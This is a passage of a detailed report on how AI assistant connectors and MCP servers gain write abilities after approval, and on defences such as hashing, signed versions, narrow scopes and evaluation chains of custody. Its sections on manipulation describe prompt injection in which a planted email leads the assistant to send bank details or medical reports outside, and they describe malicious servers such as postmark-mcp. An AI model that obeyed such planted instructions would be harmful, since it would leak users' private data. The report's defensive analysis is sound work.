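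An administrator in Microsoft Entra, where an organisation manages its accounts and the apps that may use them, consents to the connector's scopes once for the whole tenant (the organisation's area of Microsoft's cloud). Microsoft calls this a sensitive operation because it can give an app's publisher access to much of an organisation's data. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* advises administrators to check that the permissions match the features they expect, and to refuse consent if an app seems to request more than it needs.

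That advice is awkward for an organisation that wants Claude only to search. Anthropic explains that the consent screen lists every permission the connector requests, including write permissions. The administrator can accept them all and then revoke the write permissions one at a time in Entra.

On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the Claude account then sets each write tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Enterprise customers can also enable write tools for only some of their staff.

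Finally, Claude by default asks the employee to confirm before it sends or forwards an email, sends a Teams message, sets an automatic reply, or creates, changes, deletes or answers a calendar event. An employee may be able to turn off these requests for a tool by choosing "Always allow". In "Automatically approve" mode, these actions can run without confirmation unless the organisation requires approval or an automated check flags them as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

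The Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans have no organisation settings, so they lack the middle gate. If the Entra administrator has consented to the writing scopes for the whole tenant, an employee could connect a work account to a private Pro subscription and have Claude send email from it, even if the employer's own Claude account blocks the sending tool. Within an employer's Team or Enterprise account, a Claude owner and an Entra administrator both have to approve the connector. AdminDroid, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, says this prevents employees from adopting the connector without the IT department's knowledge, but a private account needs only the Entra administrator's approval. To stop employees from using private accounts this way, an employer has to restrict the connector to named people in Entra or turn on a Claude setting that prevents work accounts from being used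 with outside Claude accounts.

### What changes on or after 9 December

Two separate restrictions apply to Team and Enterprise organisations that added the connector before 9 November 2026. The default block keeps some write tools switched off in organisations that were using the connector before those tools launched. An approval limit covers 11 tools that send messages, change calendars or set automatic replies. Even where these tools are on, employees have to confirm each use and can't choose "Always allow".

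Since November, administrators have been able to lift both restrictions early. Setting one of the 11 tools to "Always allow" turns it on at once if it was off, and lets employees stop the questions for that tool. Anthropic warns that if an employee previously chose "Always allow" for the tool, that choice can take effect immediately, stopping the questions without a new decision by the employee.

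On or after 9 December, if the administrator has done nothing, Anthropic will turn on the write tools that are still blocked by default and set them to "Needs approval". It will also remove the approval limit, but any of the 11 tools that the administrator hasn't set individually will likewise go to "Needs approval". Employees in an organisation that never changes the settings will have more tools but will still have to confirm each use. Tools that an administrator has explicitly set to "Blocked" will stay off, as will all tools of a blocked connector.

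Employees currently can't use tools that are blocked by default or tools that an administrator has set to "Blocked". In December, Anthropic will unblock the tools that are blocked only by default. An administrator who saw in October that sending was off and left it that way may have meant to keep it off, but the December change will still turn it on.

The change doesn't apply to everyone:

| Account | Effect of the December change |
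| --- | --- |
| Team or Enterprise, connector added before 9 November | Default blocks end and the approval limit goes |
| Team or Enterprise, connector first added after 9 November | None. The approval limit never applied, and administrators can already choose "Always allow" |
| Organisation that has enabled Claude's HIPAA configuration | None. Its blocks and limits stay, whatever its install date |
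| Work account on a Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan | None. The user can already choose "Always allow" |
| Personal Microsoft account | None. The write tools are already on, and no administrator is involved |

Anthropic offers a special configuration for organisations that handle health information protected by HIPAA, a US law. In these organisations, the approval limit still applies even if an administrator sets a tool to "Always allow". Removing the connector and adding it again doesn't normally change an organisation's install date.

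In December, some scheduled tasks, which run at a set time without anyone watching, may lose access to tools that need approval. For example, a task that emails a weekly summary for a company might stop working. An administrator could prevent this by choosing "Always allow", but Claude may then send email from some scheduled tasks without asking anyone.

The change hadn't happened by 5 December. Anthropic still listed it under "Coming" on 30 November, and "on or after" means the company could make it later than the 9th.

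### How repairing a reading tool can open the way to writing

The three gates can also open through decisions unrelated to write access. The following path is an inference from Anthropic's documented rules, not a reported incident.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has a Team plan and added the connector in April 2026, when it could only read. In November, an employee asks Claude which Teams groups they belong to, and the request fails with a "Missing scope" error. Listing teams requires `Team.ReadBasic.All`, a read scope that Anthropic added to the connector after the insurer had consented. Disconnecting and reconnecting doesn't help, because Microsoft doesn't show the consent screen again to a tenant that has already approved the connector. The documented fix is for an Entra administrator to grant consent again for the whole tenant.

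The administrator opens the consent link, sees a long list that includes the missing scope, and accepts it. The error disappears. But the insurer has now also granted `Mail.Send` and the other writing scopes. If the tool for sending email is among those blocked by default, its gates open in this order:

| Date | Event | Server lists the tool | Scope granted | Claude setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
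| April 2026 | The insurer consents to a read-only connector | No | No | – |
| 7 July | Anthropic launches the write tools | Yes | No | Blocked by default |
| November | The administrator repeats consent to repair the Teams error | Yes | Yes | Blocked by default |
| 9 December or later | Anthropic ends the default block | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |

After the last step, Claude needs only the employee's confirmation to send email, though nobody at the insurer ever decided that it should be able to. Claude should still need that confirmation in "Automatically approve" mode, since the insurer's setting requires approval.

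Both of the last two events are necessary. Without the administrator's repeated consent, Anthropic would still switch the tool on in December, but Microsoft would refuse the request because the insurer had never granted the scope. If Anthropic kept the default block, the repeated consent would have no effect on the insurer's own Claude account.

Directly below the fix for the error, Anthropic warns that repeating consent grants all current permissions, including write permissions, and tells administrators to revoke again any they had revoked on purpose. The insurer's administrator could easily conclude that this doesn't apply to them. The connector had no write permissions when they approved it, so they never revoked any.

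Administrators who revoked several scopes on purpose can accidentally restore all of them when they only want one back. Anthropic's instructions for restoring a permission are to repeat the consent, which returns every scope to its default state. Suppose an administrator revoked `Mail.Send` in July and `Files.Read.All` in August, then repeated the consent in October so that Claude could read files again. Claude would also get `Mail.Send` back.

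An exemption from network rules can also widen in this way. Some organisations allow sign-ins only from their own network. The connector can't meet this rule because its requests come from Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic recommends exempting those servers' internet addresses. The exemption covers everything the connector does, so one granted when Claude could only read would also apply to sending and deleting.

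To prevent write access, the insurer can revoke the write scopes after repairing the error or set each write tool to "Blocked" before the default ends. Revoking the scopes is the stronger measure because it also covers employees who connect their work accounts to private Claude subscriptions, but repeating the consent undoes it.

### What a mistaken or manipulated assistant can do

Users can check a read-only assistant's answer for mistakes before acting on it, but if an assistant has write tools, a customer may have already read an email containing the mistake.

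The difference is largest when someone manipulates the assistant. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a claims handler at the insurer asks Claude to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to look for bank details and send them to an outside address. If Claude follows the instruction, it may collect the details, and with `Mail.Send` it can also email them to the attacker. The connector's reading tools alone give it no way to send them.

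Human attackers already use these abilities. According to Elastic's *O365 Exchange Suspicious Mailbox Right Delegation*, an intruder who controls someone's account may message colleagues from it and create inbox rules so the messages escape spam and phishing filters. The connector now has tools for sending messages and creating inbox rules. A message from a colleague's real account is also more convincing than one from a stranger.

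Anthropic's safeguards limit some of this damage. Claude can't send attachments, though it could copy text from a customer's file into an email. Each user can make only a limited number of writes and sends through Claude and reach a limited number of recipients, which should stop a runaway task from emailing a whole customer list. Files that Claude deletes go to the recycle bin, where the user can recover them. Microsoft's audit log records each request the connector makes, so an investigator can reconstruct what happened.

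Emails from Claude also carry a header that marks them as an agent's work. Mail programs usually hide such headers, so the mark probably helps investigators more than recipients. Calendar changes, file changes and Teams messages have no such mark. A colleague who gets a Teams message from Claude sees only the employee's name, unless the message mentions Claude.

User approval is the main safeguard, and the choice of the 11 tools that got special treatment is mostly sensible, since they reach other people or send messages in the user's name. Creating a calendar event belongs on the list because Microsoft automatically sends the attendees an invitation. Anthropic named eight tools on 29 October and by mid-November had added deleting an event, answering an invitation and setting an automatic reply.

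The other 24 write tools never had this protection, so an administrator could already set them to "Always allow". They include tools for deleting a folder, replacing a file's content and creating an inbox rule. Creating a rule arguably needs the protection more than answering an invitation does, because an Outlook rule can keep moving or deleting incoming messages long after the conversation ends, and the user may not notice the missing messages.

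The value of an approval depends on how carefully people read what they approve. In the formula from the first section, "Always allow" sets $p_{\text{approve}}$ to 1. If the insurer's staff would have stopped 90% of mistaken emails, the new setting lets through ten times as many. If they were approving everything without looking, it lets through no more than before, because their approval wasn't stopping any.

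### Was the expansion silent?

Anthropic announced the July expansion in dated release notes that named the services involved and explained what administrators had to do, so it wasn't a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. Existing customers had to renew their consent before the write scopes took effect, and the default block gave them a second chance to decline. They had far more protection than GPT-4o users had in April 2025.

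Anthropic's help pages date the launch of the Teams tools to September but don't give the day. The release notes, which run to 12 November, don't mention the launch, the new approval rules or the plan for December. An administrator who relied on the release notes would still believe that Claude couldn't write in Teams.

Anthropic announced the December change in its help pages at least three weeks ahead and shows some administrators notices about the affected tools, so it is hard to call the change silent. But administrators who kept the write tools off in October by ignoring them will have them turned on in December if they still do nothing. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking each organisation to choose before the block ended, though administrators who never open the settings would have kept a read-only connector indefinitely. Requiring approval for each use is a reasonable compromise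 if the employees who get the new tools know what they are approving.

The help pages are also a poor record of what Anthropic promised at a given time, because the company rewrites them in place. In the guide as it stood on 29 October, the block lasted "until an admin enables them". By mid-November, the guide had changed this to "until at least December 9, 2026". Older statements can also remain alongside newer ones that contradict them. On 19 November, the guide still stated that an administrator must enable all write tools, but it also announced that Anthropic would soon turn some on itself. An organisation that wants to show later what it agreed to has to save dated copies of the pages.

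The expansion also left earlier risk reviews out of date. The April assessment by Office 365 for IT Pros was correct when it appeared, but by the end of July it was wrong about email and documents, and by the end of September about chats too. If an insurer had approved the connector on the same reasoning, its approval would be for a product with 7 reading tools, while its staff used one that could have 42.

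Microsoft has since made a similar change to its own assistant. In release notes dated 1 December 2026, it announced that Copilot's previously read-only connectors to outside apps can now create, update and delete content in those apps, according to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026). Copilot also asks before each change by default and lets users choose "Always allow".

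## ChatGPT apps and MCP servers whose tools change after approval

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Google and Microsoft connectors write tools in March 2026, almost four months before Anthropic did the same for Claude's Microsoft 365 connector. OpenAI calls a connector an app and a tool an action. It builds some apps, partners such as HubSpot build others, and customers can add their own MCP servers. A company that neither OpenAI nor the customer controls may therefore change what ChatGPT can do in an outside service.

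### Five apps that gained write actions

HubSpot sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. In July 2025, HubSpot described its ChatGPT app as read-only and limited to four main kinds of record: contacts, companies, deals and tickets. On 26 February 2026, HubSpot (2026) announced that ChatGPT could also create and update records. HubSpot's help page, dated the next day, lists 18 kinds of record that ChatGPT can read, including invoices and logged emails. ChatGPT can create and update 11 of these and delete none.

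A month later, on 27 March, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced new versions of the apps for Box and Dropbox (file storage), Notion (shared documents) and Linear (project tracking). The new versions added actions, including write actions where the app supported them. Their permission scopes differ widely, according to OpenAI's developer forum post *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*. Box's `root_readwrite` covers reading and writing all of a user's files and folders. Dropbox has separate scopes for reading files, writing files and changing how users share them. Linear has only `read` and `write`, and the post lists no scopes for Notion. An organisation that wants ChatGPT to read Notion but not write to it therefore can't withhold a writing scope and has to use ChatGPT's own settings.

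None of these updates took full effect until several people had acted. The HubSpot steps come from HubSpot's *Take Action with ChatGPT* and the help page:

| | Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox | HubSpot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT administrator | Reviews each app and enables the actions the workspace needs | Clicks "Enable for workspace", then "Publish" |
| Scopes | An administrator authorises the new ones where necessary | A HubSpot administrator uninstalls and reconnects the app, selecting the new permissions |
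| Existing user | May have to reconnect the app | Clicks "Upgrade", signs in to HubSpot again and selects the permissions |

These steps protected organisations that did nothing, but they are easy to complete without much thought. The window where a ChatGPT administrator approves the HubSpot update is headed "Enable the updated HubSpot app", which someone in a hurry could mistake for routine maintenance. The help page's FAQ also still described access to contacts and deals as read-only, while a table further up showed that ChatGPT could edit both.

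Giving people access to HubSpot's app is also much easier than taking it away. A HubSpot administrator can open the app to every user in the company but can't undo this. If the administrator uninstalls the app, each user's connection keeps working until that user removes it. The ChatGPT administrator can turn the app off in the company's workspace, but an employee could probably still connect through a private ChatGPT account. On request, OpenAI will block an Enterprise customer's staff from making new connections through private accounts, but only for certain apps. The list in OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* includes Box, Dropbox, Linear and Notion but not HubSpot.

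HubSpot limits the damage from a mistake by letting ChatGPT change at most ten records per request, and only records that the user could already change. HubSpot's audit log records the user and the ChatGPT app for every change, so the company can find the affected records afterwards.

### Three policies for future actions

Administrators can decide in advance what happens when an app gains an action. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples uses an email app that can search messages, and the app's developer adds two actions, one for reading attachments and one for sending email. Under "New actions", OpenAI offers three policies:

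| Policy | Reading attachments | Sending email | Searching (already on) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enable all new actions | On | On | Stays on |
| Only enable new read actions | On | Off | Stays on |
| Disable new actions | Off | Off | Stays on |

The policies don't apply retroactively. If the sending action is already on when the insurer chooses "Disable new actions", it stays on until an administrator turns it off separately.

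When OpenAI introduced controls for custom connectors in November 2025, it turned new actions off by default but left modified actions on or off, as they had been before the change. If a developer changed a search action so that it also marked messages as read, the action could stay on in an organisation that had enabled it only for searching.

In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, although new workspaces start with a selected set on. In ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies, apps are on by default. When OpenAI combined Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its Google Drive app in March 2026, it left the combined app's new actions off in Enterprise and Edu but turned them on in Business. A small company without a full-time administrator is therefore more likely to get new abilities that nobody there chose. OpenAI's page doesn't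 list defaults by plan for the "New actions" policy, so administrators have to check the setting in their own workspace.

Some apps have no settings for individual actions or no "New actions" policy. OpenAI doesn't name them. If an app has neither, an administrator can only decide who may use it. If the developer adds a write action the insurer doesn't want, the insurer has to accept it or stop using the app.

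Another setting determines when ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation before it acts. It ranges from "Always ask", which also covers reading, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for individual apps and labels as elevated risk. These settings apply only to conversations. For OpenAI's workspace agents, which carry out recurring tasks, the person who builds the agent decides which actions it can use and when it asks for confirmation. The insurer could require confirmation for every email sent from a chat and still have an agent that sends email without asking.

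### Why approving a scope doesn't turn on an action

OpenAI treats the outside service's approval, the scopes and the action settings as separate checks. Different people may control them, as with Claude's connector. A Microsoft administrator decides what OpenAI's software may do with the company's mailboxes, and a ChatGPT administrator decides which of those actions ChatGPT will offer to staff.

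On 11 March 2026, OpenAI expanded the scopes that ChatGPT's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint apps request, and noted that approving them wouldn't enable any new action. Two days later it announced the apps' write actions, which stayed off until a ChatGPT administrator separately enabled them.

Organisations can approve scopes for actions that aren't available yet. ChatGPT's list of Microsoft permissions labels these actions "Upcoming" so that administrators can review them in advance. Suppose the insurer's Microsoft administrator approves the scope for one in May, and the ChatGPT administrator has chosen "Enable all new actions". When OpenAI releases the action in July, it will be on without any further decision by either administrator. Users may have to reconnect, and ChatGPT may still ask before each use, but nobody at the insurer will have considered whether staff should have the action.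 If the ChatGPT administrator had chosen "Disable new actions", the early approval would have had no effect in ChatGPT.

The label "Approved" can also mislead, because it means only that the permission was part of the last approval an administrator completed through ChatGPT. The Microsoft administrator may have since revoked the permission in Microsoft Entra, so only Entra shows which permissions OpenAI's software currently has.

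OpenAI's approval process has one advantage over the process for Claude's connector. In ChatGPT, the administrator can switch off optional permissions before sending the request to Microsoft, whereas an administrator for Claude's connector may have to accept every permission and then revoke the unwanted ones. The ChatGPT administrator can remove permissions that enabled actions require only after disabling those actions. On Microsoft's screen, the administrator can then only accept or refuse the whole request, which may cover several apps at once.

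After the March updates, new users could fail to connect an app if the workspace had enabled actions whose scopes nobody had authorised. An administrator can fix this by authorising the scopes or turning the actions off. Authorising the scopes makes every feature work, but OpenAI advises against broadening permissions just to make a setting available. Its Slack update in June 2026 put less pressure on administrators to accept new scopes, because the older features kept working if they declined.

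### When write actions disappeared

In spring 2026, OpenAI reported a fault in which ChatGPT automatically disabled write actions that organisations had enabled for some workspace connectors. Pingoru's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026), an outage tracker's record, dates the report to 29 April and the recovery to 5 May, almost six days later. In the meantime, OpenAI told administrators that they could turn the actions back on manually.

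This too was version drift. Losing write access is less of a security risk than gaining it, because the assistant can no longer delete anything by mistake. But a sales team that relied on ChatGPT to log calls in HubSpot would have found gaps in its records if the fault affected its workspace. An administrator restoring the actions without a list of which had been on would have had to rely on memory, and could easily have enabled more than before.

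The opposite fault had occurred on 16 July 2025, when ChatGPT turned connectors on automatically. OpenAI's *Connectors are automatically enabled in ChatGPT* (2025) shows that the company resolved the problem about an hour and a half after it started investigating, but doesn't state which connectors or customers the fault affected.

On 2 October 2025, an internal update applied a highly restrictive role to every Enterprise and Edu workspace, according to OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025). Some users lost MCP connectors, search and several other features, most of them for more than two hours. The update also made ChatGPT Record, which records and transcribes meetings, available in some workspaces that had switched it off. OpenAI promised to introduce such updates in stages and to improve its alerts for unusual permissions.

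In all three incidents, no app developer had changed anything and no administrator had made a decision. An organisation that checks its settings only when a vendor announces an update would have missed them.

### What a client learns from a list of tools

Many newer apps use MCP, and so do the servers that customers add themselves. In MCP, the client is the part of an AI application that talks to a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes how the client learns what a server offers.

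When a client sends a `tools/list` request, the server returns a definition of each tool. Besides the name, description and expected inputs, a definition can include a display title, icons, the format of the results and labels about the tool's behaviour. A long list may arrive in several parts. In the specification's example, the client may keep the list for five minutes before requesting it again.

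When a server's tool list changes, subscribed clients should get a notification that contains only the message `notifications/tools/list_changed`. It doesn't identify which tool changed or how, so a corrected typo and a new tool that deletes files produce the same notification. To find out what changed, the client has to request the list again and compare it with the old one, if it kept a copy. The specification doesn't give tool definitions a version number, hash or signature that the client could check instead.

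Two people can also get different tool lists from the same server, because the specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. An administrator who inspects the server with read access might see two tools, while an employee with broader access sees five. Granting a new scope can therefore lengthen the list even though the developer has changed nothing.

OpenAI has added a safeguard for custom MCP servers that the protocol itself lacks. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. If the developer later adds a tool, staff can't use it until an administrator presses "Refresh", reviews the changes and publishes the update. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions are off by default, and ChatGPT shows the old and new versions of a changed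 action either side by side or as a line-by-line diff.

This is a much better default than accepting every change, but the snapshot can stop a tool from working. Suppose the developer of the insurer's claims server makes the policy number a required input. ChatGPT keeps sending requests in the old form, and these may fail. An added optional input would probably cause no trouble. OpenAI doesn't notify the administrator that the server needs review, and the error message doesn't prompt the user to notify them either. The administrator may first learn of the problem when staff complain that the tool has broken.

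### Why a read-only label is only a hint

A client could ask for confirmation only when a tool might change something, if it knew which tools those were. MCP has four labels for this purpose, called annotations. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed them in March, a year after introducing them:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
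| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with people, websites or services outside a closed system | True |

A client that follows the cautious defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that could destroy data and reach the outside world. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

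The server's developer writes the annotations, and MCP doesn't check them against the code. A tool marked as read-only can therefore delete files, either because the developer lied or because they later added a write operation and forgot to change the label.

People involved in designing MCP disagreed about whether labels such as "read-only" were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's title. The project kept the labels but called them hints, and left each client to decide how much weight to give them. This approach is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, since it can check the labels. But a read-only label is no reason to skip a confirmation when the tool comes from a server an employee found on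 the internet.

Even an accurate label describes only one tool. Model Context Protocol adopts Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Suppose the insurer's assistant can already read incoming email and send replies, and a newly enabled action lets it read customers' medical reports. The new action is correctly labeled read-only, but a prompt injection in an email could now make the assistant send a report to an outside address. ChatGPT's "Only enable new read actions" policy keeps out new actions that change data, but it would let this one through.

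The project recommends using network controls or a restricted environment to enforce essential limits, and treating annotations as extra information. At the time of its review, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

### A change behind an unchanged definition

A tool's definition describes the tool, but the code that runs is on the server. The developer can rewrite that code, connect it to a different database or send copies of its results elsewhere without changing the definition. The server then has no new tool list to announce, and a client that compares the current definition with the earlier one finds no difference.

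Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a provider maliciously changes a tool after users have approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper program whose provider later reprograms it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload them. The provider keeps the version number at 1.0 so that users aren't asked to approve the program again.

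A real case came to light in September 2025. An outside developer had copied the official MCP server of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, and published the copy as postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. Koi Security, which discovered the problem, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. The sender and the intended recipients wouldn't see the extra address.

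The developer removed the package after 1,643 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports 1,500 downloads a week. Neither figure shows how many companies used the bad version or how many emails it copied, because one company can download a package many times and never run it.

Koi describes the earlier versions as a phase in which the package gained its users' trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) suggests that this phase lasted only two days, since the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on the 17th. Most of the trust therefore probably came from Postmark's name and the copied code. The case combined impersonation with a later change, and a defence against only one of them would not have stopped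 the other.

A person who approved each email would have had little chance of noticing the extra address that postmark-mcp added. The specification recommends that a client show the user a tool's inputs before it calls the server. The user could have checked the recipient, subject and text and found them all correct, because the server added the address after that check.

### Hashing the approved definition

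A client can detect changes to a definition by storing a hash of it, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text. Let $d_0$ be the definition that the administrator approved, $d_t$ the one the server sends later, and $H$ the hash function. The client stores $H(d_0)$ and allows the tool only if

$$H(d_t) = H(d_0)$$

With a modern hash function, changing even one letter changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. The client should hash each tool separately, so that a new tool doesn't make all the old ones look altered. It also has to include every field of the tool's definition in the hash. If it leaves out the annotations, for example, a developer could change a tool's label from destructive to read-only without triggering the check.

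Comparing each tool's hash with the stored one catches a reworded description, an additional input or a changed label, as well as a new tool, which has no stored hash. The check takes little compute. A mismatch is not evidence of an attack, because the hash changes whether a developer corrects a spelling mistake or adds hidden instructions for the model. Someone has to look at the difference, and ChatGPT's diffs for custom servers are more useful for that than a hash alone.

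The hash doesn't cover the code. If the code changes from $c_0$ to $c_t$ while $d_t = d_0$, the fingerprints match and the client detects no change. Comparing hashes would almost certainly have missed the change to postmark-mcp, since the added line affected how the server sent emails and not how it described the tool.

Customers who ran the package themselves could have detected the change from version 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 by hashing the whole package. A company that had installed 1.0.15 and turned off automatic updates would have kept the harmless code. Customers of a remote server can't hash the code or stay on an old version, because the provider keeps the code.

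### Signed versions and renewed approval

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that adds signatures, version numbers and a list of required permissions to each definition. The provider signs the definition with a private key that it keeps secret. The client uses the matching public key to confirm that the provider signed exactly this text. It then proceeds as follows:

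1. If the signature is invalid, the client rejects the tool.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, the client asks for approval.
3. If the version number is higher than the approved one, the client asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash has changed, the client reports that the content has changed and asks again.
5. If the version number is lower, the organisation's policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
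6. After an approval, the client stores the version number, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

The signature helps against impersonation. A client that had Postmark's genuine public key could have recognised that someone else had published postmark-mcp. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. If users had accepted the key of postmark-mcp's developer, the developer could have signed version 1.0.16 properly. The client would then have asked users to approve a new version with the same description, inputs and permissions, and most would probably have agreed.

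ETDI is also meant to detect changes on the server. A tool's definition can include a hash of the backend's API contract, which formally describes the requests the backend accepts and the replies it gives. A change to the contract would require a new version. But a search tool could start saving copies of messages for its developer without changing the contract, as long as it accepted the same queries and returned the same messages. The rule that every change in function needs a new version works only if providers obey it, and a provider planning an attack would not. In the wallpaper example, the contract might well stay the same, in which case the client would detect nothing.

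Renewed approval also takes up people's time. If the insurer uses 20 servers and each publishes two versions a month, someone will have to answer 480 requests a year. If nearly all are harmless, that person will soon learn to click "approve" without reading them carefully. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the work of managing keys, the added delay and the need for many companies to adopt the system. They present a prototype but don't measure how many attacks it stops or how carefully people read the requests. The July 2026 specification still has no signature or version field for tools, so a client can't expect an ordinary server to supply them.

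### Narrow scopes

The outside service rejects any operation outside the granted scopes, regardless of the tool's description or code. Unlike a hash, a scope works even if nobody notices that the tool has changed.

Scopes are only as precise as the service makes them. Box's `root_readwrite` scope, for example, permits both correcting a typo in a contract and replacing the whole text. A scope also can't control what happens to data after the service releases it. A tool with permission to read email can pass the messages to anyone if its server can reach the internet. Customers used postmark-mcp to send email, so it needed permission to send, and that permission also covered the secret copies.

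The three defences therefore stop different changes:

| Change after approval | Hash of the definition | ETDI | Scope for reading only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server lists a new tool for sending email | Detects it | Detects it and asks for approval | Blocks the sending |
| The developer rewords a search tool's description to influence the model | Detects it | Detects it and asks for approval | No effect |
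| The search tool's code now tries to delete messages | Misses it | Misses it if the contract stays the same | Blocks the deletion |
| The search tool's code now copies messages to its developer | Misses it | Misses it if the contract stays the same | No effect |

The case in the last row needs a control outside the tool. A company that runs the server itself can limit the addresses the server may contact, so that a search tool reaches only the email service. The current version of MCP also requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so a company that sends its requests through its own gateway can block any tool that isn't on its list without reading the rest of the request. However, the gateway can't detect new code behind an approved name, and requests from ChatGPT to a vendor's server don't normally pass through the customer's network.

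Limits on network addresses wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp either, because its copies went out through the same email service as the genuine messages. To stop them, a customer would have needed a rule at that service restricting who could receive the customer's email. Without one, the best place to look for the copies was the service's delivery log, where each message would have had an extra recipient.

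## Whether published evaluations can be matched to served models

Customers of a hosted language model, like those of a remote MCP server, have no file to hash, so they need other evidence that a provider's published safety evaluation describes the system now answering their requests. Such evidence is called a chain of custody, a term from criminal investigations, where police must show that the item in court is the one they collected.

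Abraham and Bucknall examined the main providers and hosts for their Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026). They found that providers publish a lot about safety, but nothing that lets an outsider verify which system the evaluation results describe.

### How the scorecard works

The scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions are about version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four more questions apply to seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

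One person assigned all the scores, using public documents and ordinary API access, and backed each score with a source, an access date and a quotation. The evidence has more than 270 entries. Where a provider had rewritten a page, the rater could consult Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had led to similar scores. For questions on which every provider scored zero, the two searched for counterexamples.

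No second rater scored the providers independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would disagree. OpenAI has 23 of 37 points, and Cohere has 22 of 35 because the two questions about chatbots don't apply to it. OpenAI leads in points and Cohere in percentage, so one changed answer could alter the ranking.

The totals are also a poor guide to whether an outsider can match a served model to its evaluation. A provider can earn only one point for making this possible, but up to nine on three questions about notice periods and how long its models last. The answers to individual questions are more informative.

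### What the nine providers disclose

| What an outsider can find | Providers, of 9 |
| --- | --- |
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a name that stays on one version | 5 |
| Records of behaviour changes in individual models | 3 or 4 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
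| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that the provider evaluated | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

The paper gives the count for behaviour changes as "four of nine" in words but 3/9 in the brackets that follow, so the correct figure is uncertain. Either figure supports the conclusion that providers document launches and prices more reliably than changes to models already in use. The paper also uses `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, although it recognises elsewhere that Anthropic's names from that generation onwards refer to fixed snapshots. Anthropic calls this confusion "a common misconception". Neither error affects the counts that the paper reports as zero.

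The partial credit in the table is Anthropic's. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. However, for some dangerous capabilities Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those scores are useful as a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do, but they don't describe the system that customers get.

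Chatbots are even harder to match to an evaluation. Seven of the nine companies run both a chatbot and an API, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. A company can also remove a model from its chatbot and its API at different times. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but it made no change to the model in the API.

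A zero in the scorecard means Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence. A provider may well keep exact internal records of which files it tested and which it serves, but customers and researchers can't use them.

### From GPT-5's system card to the API

Abraham and Bucknall count a chain of custody as established only if the evaluation names a unique version, the API still offers that version, and the published method is detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. They use GPT-5 to show how a well-documented model can fail to meet these conditions.

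OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't specify which snapshot produced which scores. The API offers a snapshot named `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An auditor checking a score could reasonably guess at a match, since the date in the name falls in the month when OpenAI published the card, but the documents don't confirm it.

Adding a sentence to the card that links the two names would close this gap. It would be harder for the auditor to confirm that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers behind the served model's name match the ones OpenAI tested. OpenAI's own server fills in the model name in the API's reply, and no public mechanism shows that they match.

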